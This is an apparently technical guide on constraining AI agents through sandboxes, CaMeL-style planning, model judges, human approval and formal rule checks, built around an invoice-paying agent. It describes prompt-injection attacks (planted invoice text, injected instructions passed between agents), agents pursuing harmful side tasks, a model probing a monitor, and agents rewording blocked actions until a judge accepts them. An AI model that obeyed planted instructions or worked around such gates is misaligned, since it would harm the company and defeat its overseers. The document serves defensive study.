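1. It starts the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but all its changes go into the layer.
2. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
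3. It holds each outgoing network request at a proxy, and checks it against the rules and everything the command has done so far. The proxy then forwards or drops the request.
4. If the rules allow all the actions, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. If not, it discards the layer.

The translation is conservative. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data from the first as having passed to the second, even if the program wrote something unrelated.

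The trial run protects files better than it protects the outside world. A command may need a reply from the network before it can continue, so the proxy can't hold every request until the run ends. Discarding the layer doesn't undo a request that the proxy has already forwarded. A payment request would therefore have to pass every relevant check before it reached the bank.

### What Tether caught and what the tests left out

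Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. In some runs the agent did only its assigned work, and in the others it also pursued a harmful side task.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Ordinary runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

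Of the 74 ordinary runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't requested, and 7 involved contact with undeclared addresses. The researchers think these 57 blocks were correct. Tether blocked the other 17 because its tracking is cautious. A search through every file on the machine also opens the secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them.

The researchers also gave the same policy in writing to Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a language model to review an agent's actions. It blocked fewer ordinary runs than Tether (3.5% against 4.7% overall) but missed 37 of the 344 harmful runs.

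The perfect score applies only to in-scope runs, in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can model. This excludes programs that continue in the background and operations inside databases. Tether can block both altogether, but it can't follow data through them. Among the out-of-scope runs that the researchers could replay, blocking them would intercept 36.3% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. Catching a further 28.2% and 22.1%, respectively, would require someone to understand the content, such as by recognising malicious code in a file that the agent may edit.

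This exclusion matters for the invoice agent, whose orders, payments and ledger are all in databases. Tether as tested could block the agent's access to those databases, but could not track a ledger figure from a database query to an email. The error rates may also be higher on unfamiliar work, because the researchers revised their policy after trying it on benchmark runs. At a company that handles 200 invoices a day, even a 5% rate would interrupt ten of them. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that most of the blocks would be false alarms, since real attacks are rare.

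### CaMeL: planning without reading untrusted text

Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposed CaMeL, a system that does this. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return the values the program requests. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call.

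For an invoice, the privileged model might write this program, in which `extract` calls the quarantined model:

```
invoice = read_current_invoice()
facts = extract(invoice, "order number, quantity, amount")
order = look_up_order(facts.order_number)
if facts.quantity == order.quantity:
    prepare_payment(order.supplier, facts.amount)
else:
    send_query(order.supplier, order.quantity, facts.quantity)
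```

White text on the invoice can't add a payment to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the invoice. But the text can make the quarantined model return a false amount, so CaMeL also needs policies on values, such as refusing any amount above the order total. A false quantity can also lead the program to pay when it should have sent a query. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering. An attacker can influence which of the planned steps the program takes, but can't add new ones.

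Cautious labelling causes trouble here as well. The supplier's name comes from the company's own records, but the program found the record using a number from the invoice, so a cautious tracker labels the name untrusted. A policy of paying only trusted names would then block every payment. The company can avoid this by having its own software supply the order number, as in the grant described earlier.

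### How many tasks CaMeL completes

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests confirmed the security but found a large loss of performance. In the *Kairos* test, which used GPT-4.1, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 38.0% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, the system of rules for single tool calls, completed 59 and let 24 attacks through. Nobody was available to approve blocked actions in the *Kairos* test, so the loss might be smaller in an office where a clerk can approve them. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

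CaMeL lowers the success rate less with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents shared. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These figures exclude any loss from policies on values, which the researchers had switched off.

Most of the failures occurred because the program was fixed before the agent had any data. If a supplier answers a query by saying that the corrected invoice is on its website, an ordinary agent could fetch it, but a CaMeL program without that step can't. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a less rigid system, which lets a model keep using tools after it has read untrusted text but restricts the calls according to the labels on what the model has read. Both this system and CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks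 in a test on AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks. The company could use a fixed program for routine invoices, which need the same few steps each time, and pass the rest to a clerk.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three agents used CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent both messages.

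The researchers' remedy is to split each request into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which goes into variables that this model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two-part requests. Older models accounted for much of the 12.9%, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The paper warns that this doesn't show general immunity, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test.

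The interpreter's tracking also has a known gap. Suppose a program marks an invoice as not urgent and changes the mark only if the invoice contains the word "overdue". If the word is absent, the mark doesn't change and may keep its trusted label, even though its value now depends on the invoice.

### Checking the plan before it runs

Software can examine the whole plan in advance when the plan is a fixed program, which isn't possible with an ordinary agent. CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time, but Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their system converts the program into a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, then tests whether a requirement holds along every path. If a path breaks the requirement, the system describes that path to the privileged model, which can revise the program.

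This makes it possible to check the duty to confirm payments, which a gate that could only allow or block could not enforce. The program's text shows whether every path that includes a payment also includes a confirmation. The sample program above would fail because it never sends one. The method treats loops as though they could run any number of times, so it rejects some safe programs. It also can't guarantee that a planned step succeeds. If the mail server is down when the program reaches the confirmation, the payment remains unconfirmed.

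## Constraints that need a judgement by a model or a person

Checking a plan in advance can show that the agent will email a supplier after every payment, but not what the email will say. For example, the agent might tell a supplier's new help desk that Ms Kowalska can't approve the invoice until she is out of hospital. The constraint on personal data forbids this, but the company's stricter substitute would block the email only because of its address. To enforce something closer to what the company meant, a model or a person has to read the email and decide whether it is allowed, and both make mistakes. Ray's theorem on exact enforcement assumed that such decisions are correct. Since they sometimes aren't, the company can only choose how often the gate is wrong and whether it tends to block acceptable emails or let forbidden ones through.

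### Misses and false blocks

A judge is a model that estimates whether an action breaks a constraint. In Ray's experiments it returns a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the action if *s* reaches a threshold θ. This gives two error rates:

miss rate β = P(*s* < θ | violation)

false-block rate α = P(*s* ≥ θ | permitted action)

You can't tell from either rate how many blocks are mistakes, because one is a share of violations and the other is a share of permitted actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 emails contain forbidden personal data, and the judge misses 5% of violations and blocks 2% of permitted emails. It will then block 9 or 10 violations and about 20 permitted emails.

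Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. The following invented figures describe a judge that gives only three scores.

| Score | Share of violations | Share of permitted emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 4% | 17.5 |
| Medium | 25% | 16% | 1.6 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of violations and blocks 4% of permitted emails. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses 5% of violations and blocks 20% of permitted emails. Blocking a random half of the medium-score emails gives error rates halfway between these. Plotting these pairs of error rates gives a curve that shows how much one error rises as the other falls.

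Ray uses a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that no rule with the same information can do better than this curve. If *I* is what the gate can observe before the action, the curve is

roc<sub>*I*</sub>(β) = the lowest false-block rate of any rule that uses only *I* and misses at most a share β of violations

The best rule blocks observations in order of the ratio in the last column, starting with the highest. Any other rule that catches as many violations must replace some of these observations with ones with a lower ratio. The replacements include more permitted emails for each violation, so the false-block rate rises. The limit also applies to a committee of models, or to a program wrapped around a model, if it has only the same information.

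A better model can get closer to the curve for a given email text, but only more information can move the curve. Ray tested the effect of knowing an instruction's source, using 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair had identical text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that reads only the call can only guess which one is unauthorised. When told the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the rest.

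A model that judges an agent's actions may become less accurate when given more information, although the best possible rule never would. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its accuracy fell when the engineers added the agent's messages and the tools' outputs to its input.

### How small error rates add up

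An agent takes many steps, and each gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If a share *q* of steps are violations and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *H* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*β)<sup>*H*</sup>

Suppose a tenth of 100 steps are violations and the judge misses 5% of them. Each step then has a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 chance of being a missed violation, and the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Reducing this to 5% would require a judge that misses only about 0.5% of violations.

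False blocks add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly blocks 2% of permitted actions, a bookkeeping agent that sends 50 permitted emails a day would have at least one wrongly blocked on about 64% of days (1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64).

The company would probably see violations in far fewer than one in ten emails. But even if only one email in 1,000 contains forbidden personal data, a judge that misses 5% of violations has about a 46% chance of letting at least one through in a year of 250 working days.

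Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that overlooks a particular phrase will probably overlook it every time, so its misses will be concentrated in fewer runs. If the company doesn't know how the errors are related, it can use the more cautious bound that the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Keeping the miss rate below δ/*H* therefore keeps the overall chance below δ, even if every step is a violation.

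### Choosing the threshold from examples

Ray sets the threshold using a method called conformal calibration, which needs a set of known violations. The judge scores all *n* of them, and the gate uses the *k*-th lowest score as its threshold, where

*k* = ⌊(*n* + 1)τ⌋

and τ is the target miss rate. The brackets mean rounding down. If future violations resemble the examples, a new violation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of *n* + 1 scores. The chance that it falls below the threshold is then at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than τ.

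With few known violations, *k* can be zero. No score then qualifies as a threshold, and the gate can only meet the target by blocking everything. To avoid this, a 5% target needs at least 19 known violations.

This happened in Ray's main experiment, in which 23 judges scored 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Ray calibrated on half of the instructions and tested on the other half, which left only 17 or 18 violations for setting the threshold. Every judge, however good, therefore had to block every instruction to meet the 5% target.

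At a 10% target, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions. With so few examples, the threshold was the lowest score of any known violation, so one harmless-looking attack could lower it enough to block many permitted instructions. The judges also received only the instructions, not the history of the task, and a request to send money can look the same whether it comes from a user or an attacker.

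Judges did better on a set of 60 written-out tool calls. At the same 10% target, a model with 7 billion parameters blocked 3% of permitted calls, while one with 3 billion blocked 58%. A 10% target can therefore be practical or unworkable, depending on the judge and the cases.

Applying the cautious bound to the invoice agent would require far more data. Keeping the chance of a miss below 5% over 100 steps means a target of 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 known violations. The company is unlikely to have that many real emails that leaked personal data. It could write examples, but the guarantee would then cover only emails that resemble them. An attacker can also mislead a judge by inserting text into what it reads, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary violations gives no guarantee during an attack.

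### Judges that approve coding agents' actions

Anthropic's judge for Claude Code has two stages. A fast model first reads the proposed action and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reasons about it at length and may allow it. The second stage reduced false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. But it raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second stage reviews only flagged actions, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed.

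In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A judge for the bookkeeping agent could make the same mistake if a clerk wrote "sort out this supplier's account" and the agent proposed changing the bank details.

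The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from few cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate. One important reason was that some file edits never reached the judge.

OpenAI uses a similar judge for its coding agent Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the judge caught 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped. They also found ways to mislead the judge, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

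If a judge times out or gives an unreadable answer, the gate should hold the email, just as it refuses a call when an exact check crashes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) likewise proposes written contracts for agents in which an undecided check of a safety rule counts as a failure. The company should let the judge block emails that the exact rules allow, but never release one that they forbid, so that the judge's mistakes can't weaken the limits the company already enforces.

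### How blocking changes what the agent does next

Ray also tested gates on live agents in 949 AgentDojo runs for each arrangement, with attackers' instructions planted in the data.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks but greatly reduced task completion, and the lenient gate's improvement could be due to chance. On office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

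A repeat of the experiment compared the same tasks and attacks with and without the strict gate. In 389 matched pairs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. A refusal becomes part of the model's input and can change its plan. The new plan may be safer, or it may lead the agent into an attack that it would otherwise have avoided.

Recorded runs without a gate can't show how well a gate will work. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that behave identically until the gate blocks something. One then stops, while the other proposes a new violation. The judge's error rates are the same for both, but the second system needs more blocking to be safe.

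Many agents look for another route after a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, one interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue with a different approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. The bookkeeping agent might similarly reword a blocked email until the judge accepts it. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 40% with ten attempts and 14% with three.

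A gate can respond by counting its refusals. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Ray gives an example with two attempts, where at most 5% of runs may end in a violation. The best gate that uses the full history wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 permitted actions per run, while the best gate that uses a fixed threshold wrongly blocks 1.14.

Looking for another route after a refusal can also be useful. Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The judge reviewed 720 of them and refused 7. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it asked the user.

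### What people catch

Asking a person is the usual fallback when a judge can't decide. Wang and colleagues compared 21 agent products and found that 15 ask users to approve actions while the agent works. They argue that even a perfect model couldn't make some decisions, because the necessary facts aren't in its input. For example, the head of accounts may have agreed a new price by phone.

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the rate at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests that they read plans more critically than requests for single actions.

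Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's judge blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They stopped six commands that the judge had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

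Anthropic published the results to support making the judge the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A clerk responsible for the company's money may be more careful, but the decline over a session is still a warning for a company that plans to have one clerk approve 200 payments a day.

Users also find ways to avoid the requests. Of 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to dismiss them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that habit, fatigue and the need to keep working could explain repeated approval, so it may not show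 growing trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effects clear, as with a request to run `python3 setup.py`.

### Letting users set rules in advance

Standing rules could reduce the number of requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements among 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

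People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. In a second group, a model screened the actions and referred all seven cases of overreach to the user, but users approved 46% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and these rules blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

The rules did little because people chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Their few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The company should therefore prohibit an action outright when it already knows the answer is no, instead of leaving a clerk to decide again under time pressure.

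### Predicting what a person would permit

Another way to reduce the number of requests is to predict the answers. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide which personal data an assistant could share with its tools. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

None of the participants made the right decision about every item. Sharing too much was more common than sharing too little, although participants were cautious with very sensitive data such as social security numbers. They shared unnecessary items 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed them, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised that it didn't. A permission request that explains why the agent needs the data could therefore prevent some mistakes, provided the explanation doesn't come from the agent.

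Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict each person's decisions, using that person's earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that the person would have refused. When the system answered only if it was highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

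Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from a person. Granting every request would have been slightly more accurate, since people granted about 69% of the requests in the data. Answers to one to four earlier tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

The measure of success was agreement with the person, so a system that copied someone's oversharing would count as accurate. Like rules mined from a log, a system trained on the clerks' past decisions would copy their mistakes. The company could use such predictions to put requests in order or fill in a suggested answer, but it shouldn't use them to release payments.

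### What the approver needs to know

People may also approve harmful actions because the approval request leaves out the important facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look normal, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

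Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
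| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and there was no further gain for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests. The summaries in this experiment were correct, but in a separate test, the monitor that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of violations. A reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

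For computer commands, a trial run like the one in Tether can supply the missing facts. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the approver gets a short report of the command's effects. In one test, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote source code. In another, a database update deleted three tables. Claude Code's judge allowed both commands, but the reports showed the damage. The agent then used the reason for each refusal to finish the task safely, for example by backing up the database and running only the necessary part of the update.

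The bookkeeping agent's approval request should show the supplier, the amount, the account and any difference from the purchase order, all taken from the company's records. If the agent wrote the summary, a planted instruction could change what the clerk reads.

### Which decisions merit a person's attention

A clerk who spent 33 seconds on each of 200 payments would need almost two hours a day, and would probably pay less attention as the day went on. Exact rules should handle everything they can first. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar division of work. The sandbox limits what the agent can do without asking, a judge can approve low-risk requests to go beyond those limits, and the user decides the rest. In the example of 10,000 actions, this left only three questions for users.

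A person's attention is most useful when a mistake would be costly and hard to reverse, and when the person knows or can find out something the software can't. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends considering reversibility for each action, because two actions of the same type can carry different risks. For example, deleting a draft the agent has just created doesn't need approval, but deleting the only copy of a contract does. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Song's contracts send cases to a person when they involve personal data or changes with wide effects.

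The company could divide the invoice agent's decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Look up an order or create a draft | Exact rules |
| Pay an invoice that matches its order, within the cap and to the account on file | Exact rules, then a clerk releases the day's list |
| Pay more than the order states | A clerk, with the invoice and order side by side |
| Change bank details or add a supplier | A clerk, after calling a number already on file |
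| Send an email to an approved address | Exact rules, with a judge that can hold it for a clerk |
| Send an email to an unapproved address, other than the standard form | A clerk |

The clerk would then make perhaps a dozen separate decisions a day, with time to call a supplier when something looks wrong. The company could occasionally add a fake request that should be refused, as Anthropic did in its experiment, to check whether the clerk is still reading the requests. If nobody is available, the request should wait, even if the supplier is paid a day late.

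## Testing the rules and their enforcement

The company now has written rules, a gateway that applies them, and a clerk who decides the cases the rules don't settle. Any of the three may be a source of mistakes. The rules are the easiest to check first, because software can examine them without an agent, a bank or any invoices.

### Rules that can't work as written

A rule can block the tools an agent needs to satisfy it. *NOMOS*, the system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, ran into this error with a retailer's policy that told the agent to authenticate each customer first. A model drafted a rule that blocked every tool until then, including the only two that could authenticate anyone, so the agent could never have started.

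The system finds such errors without a solver, a proof or a second model. Each rule has a condition from a fixed list and a set *T* of tools that it guards. A person prepares two tables in advance, which give the tools *E* that can satisfy each condition and the arguments that the condition reads. The main checks are then simple:

- **Deadlock:** if *T* and *E* overlap, remove the shared tools from *T*.
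- **Impossible condition:** if none of the tools in *E* exists in this environment, discard the rule.
- **Missing argument:** if a tool lacks the argument that the condition reads, remove that tool from *T*.
- **Needless approval:** if the rule requires a user's confirmation, apply it only to tools that change something.

Structural checks of this kind repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13%). When the researchers switched off all the checks for a second set of drafts, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never function. With the checks on, every rule could function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools.

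The deadlock check tests each rule separately, so it misses rules that block each other. For example, the company might forbid the agent to draft a payment before emailing the supplier, and also forbid it to email the supplier before drafting the payment. The agent could complete both steps under either rule alone, but it can't start either one when both rules apply.

### Proofs about every permitted sequence

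A solver can find conflicts like this because it analyses the rules together. It takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. The company can use a solver to check whether a rule can ever apply, or whether one rule permits something that another forbids.

A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. If *P*₁ is the old version and *P*₂ the new one, Vatsa and colleagues check whether any request satisfies

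*P*₁ ∧ ¬*P*₂ or ¬*P*₁ ∧ *P*₂

The first formula describes requests that only the old version allows, and the second describes those that only the new version allows. If no request satisfies either formula, the versions are equivalent. A language model is a poor substitute for this check. When Vatsa and colleagues asked reasoning models whether a policy would allow particular requests, the models were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

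Rules that depend on history need a statement about whole sequences of actions. Sistla and colleagues, who built Tether, write such a statement as a policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state. They then try to prove that

for every sequence of permitted actions, the resulting state is not bad

Testing cannot establish that a limit holds for every sequence of actions, because a sequence can be any length, but a proof by induction can. For example, a supplier's total *s* starts the day at zero, which is below the daily cap *c*. The gate allows a payment *v* only if *s* + *v* ≤ *c*, and the new total is *s* + *v*, so an allowed payment can't take the total above the cap. A blocked payment leaves the total unchanged. The total therefore stays within the cap after any number of actions.

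Tether's policies are written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. A language model writes each proof or proposes a counterexample, and Lean verifies it. The model may fail to find a proof, but it can't get a false one accepted. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy they used in their benchmark tests. One guarantees that if the agent starts without secret data, secret data never enters its context. Another guarantees that the agent can't raise its own privileges after reading sensitive or untrusted data. They also proved general facts about the policy language, including that the order of the rules makes no difference.

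*VeriGuard* (2025) applies proof to program code. As *NOMOS* describes the method, a model writes code for each policy along with a contract, which specifies what the code must achieve whenever certain conditions hold beforehand. An automatic verifier for Python checks the code against the contract. If the check fails, the model gets a counterexample and tries again. When the code runs, another model call translates the agent's data into the values the code expects. An error in this translation can lead to a wrong decision even if the proof is perfect. For example, if the model reads "4.300", meaning €4,300, as 4.3, the verified code will process the amount as €4.30 and treat it as below the cap.

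Tether's proofs are limited in a similar way. They cover the abstract actions that Tether infers from the agent's commands, but not the software that infers them. Sistla and colleagues tested that software by generating random chains of file operations and working out the correct verdict for each. They carried out the same chains with randomly chosen commands and compared the results. They also had a model try to get past the monitor in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the monitor as they fixed the faults it exposed.

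### Rules that no general method can check

Ray proves that when rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can determine for every rule set whether it forbids anything at all.

The proof uses an old result that two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. For any program, Ray constructs rules that carry out one step of it each time the agent acts, and that forbid something only if the program halts. Software that could always determine whether the rules ever forbid anything could also determine whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible. A gate could still enforce these rules, since it only has to carry out the next step.

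The invoice rules might reach this point if they counted both unpaid invoices and open queries, since both numbers rise and fall. A set of rules with two such counters may still be easy to analyse, but no tool can give an answer for every such set.

Ray also describes a more limited rule language in which software can always find the answer. Its counters only go up, and a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. Each supplier's counters must be independent of the others'. The language is enough for spending caps, rate limits and a ban on sending anything after the company withdraws access.

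Two simplifications make the analysis possible. First, a total that has passed the cap can never come back down, so all values above the cap can count as one. In whole euros, a €10,000 cap leaves 10,002 cases, one for each amount from 0 to 10,000 and one for anything higher. Second, every supplier has the same rule and none affects another, so analysing one supplier is enough. The gate can handle the daily reset without lowering any total by starting a new counter for each supplier and day, provided it has a trusted clock. The memory the analysis needs grows moderately with the size of the rules, but the analysis may take a very long time in the worst case.

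This language cannot express a rule that refunds may never exceed payments, because that requires comparing two counters. The company could replace the rule with a fixed limit on refunds.

### Proving the wrong thing

If the cap adds up payments by account, a proof that no account receives more than €10,000 a day will succeed, even though a supplier with two accounts can exceed the limit. The proof establishes only that the rules agree with the stated invariant, which may not be what the company meant. Vatsa and colleagues cite data exposures at Dow Jones, Verizon and Microsoft Azure in which the systems worked as configured, but the configuration was not what the administrators thought it was.

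A test can be based on the same misunderstanding as the rule it checks. The airline policy in *NOMOS* forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows the passenger to change cabin. The compiled rule blocked both. The researchers compared the gate's 228 refusals on recorded airline runs with a separate set of handwritten rules. The two agreed on every refusal because the handwritten rules had the same mistake. The researchers found the mistake only by going back to the full policy and the booking records.

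The company should therefore ask someone who didn't write the rules to decide what ought to happen in a few dozen real cases, using only the original constraints.

### Replaying permitted work

The next step is to test the gate on recordings of past work. *NOMOS* replays recordings of an agent that ran without a gate, and counts how often each rule would have refused a call in runs where the agent completed its task. A rule that often refuses calls in successful runs is probably wrong.

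This caught a rule that had passed every structural check. A telecoms policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The draft rule reversed this and forbade payment requests for overdue bills. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition also applied to a tool for restoring a phone line, but it refused none of the 44 calls to that tool, so only its use on payment requests needed correcting.

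A replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to a refusal, because the recording continues regardless. A successful run may also contain a violation that the scoring did not count. One airline rule would have refused 5 of the 6 bookings in successful runs, and most refusals of this kind occurred because the agent had made a second change without getting a new confirmation.

Suppose the company replays 42 permitted payments and the gate blocks none of them. If the true false-block rate is *p* and the payments are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁴². The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

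*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/42</sup> ≈ 6.9%

At 200 invoices, a 6.9% rate would mean nearly 14 wrongly blocked payments a day. One false block among the 42 would raise the upper limit to about 11%. The company needs 299 payments without a false block to bring the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

A gate with fixed rules gives the same verdict on the same payment every time, so replaying six payments seven times produces 42 results, of which only six are independent. The upper limit is then about 39%. The company should draw different payments at random from a period long enough to include month-end, foreign currencies and corrected invoices.

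### Planting violations and breaking the rules on purpose

Past records contain few violations, so the company has to create some for testing. A script can send forbidden calls straight to a test copy of the gateway, so the test doesn't depend on the model attempting them. Each call should break only one constraint. If a test payment exceeds the cap and also goes to an unapproved supplier, a refusal doesn't show that the cap works. The script should also try routes that bypass the gateway, since Toyoda and colleagues measured coverage and found many actions that no tool gateway checked.

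These tests may be too weak to detect a mistake. To find out, the company can introduce mistakes into a copy of the rules and rerun the tests, a method known as mutation testing. At least one test should fail for each mistake.

| Deliberate mistake | Behaviour that a test should require |
|---|---|
| Raise the cap to €100,000 | The gate blocks a second €6,000 payment to a supplier on the same day |
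| Change "at most" to "less than" | The gate allows a payment that brings the total to exactly €10,000 |
| Add up payments by account | The gate blocks the second of two €6,000 payments to different accounts of one supplier |
| Check and update the total in separate steps | The gate allows only one of two €6,000 payments that arrive together |
| Remove the check for withdrawn access | The gate blocks an email sent after a withdrawal |
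| Allow payments when the supplier file is unavailable | Payments wait until the file is back |

A test suite that tried only one payment of €150,000 would miss all of these mistakes. If no test fails after a change, either the suite has a gap or the change made no practical difference, and someone has to work out which.

Ravindran and Deochake did something similar by deleting rules from the set they had tested on 20 scenarios. The results became much worse without the rules on combinations of tools and on whether a tool behaves as declared, so their scenarios do test those rules.

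The formula for false blocks doesn't give a miss rate, because planted violations aren't a random sample of the violations that will occur. If the gate stops all 60 planted violations, the company knows the gate handles those kinds of violation.

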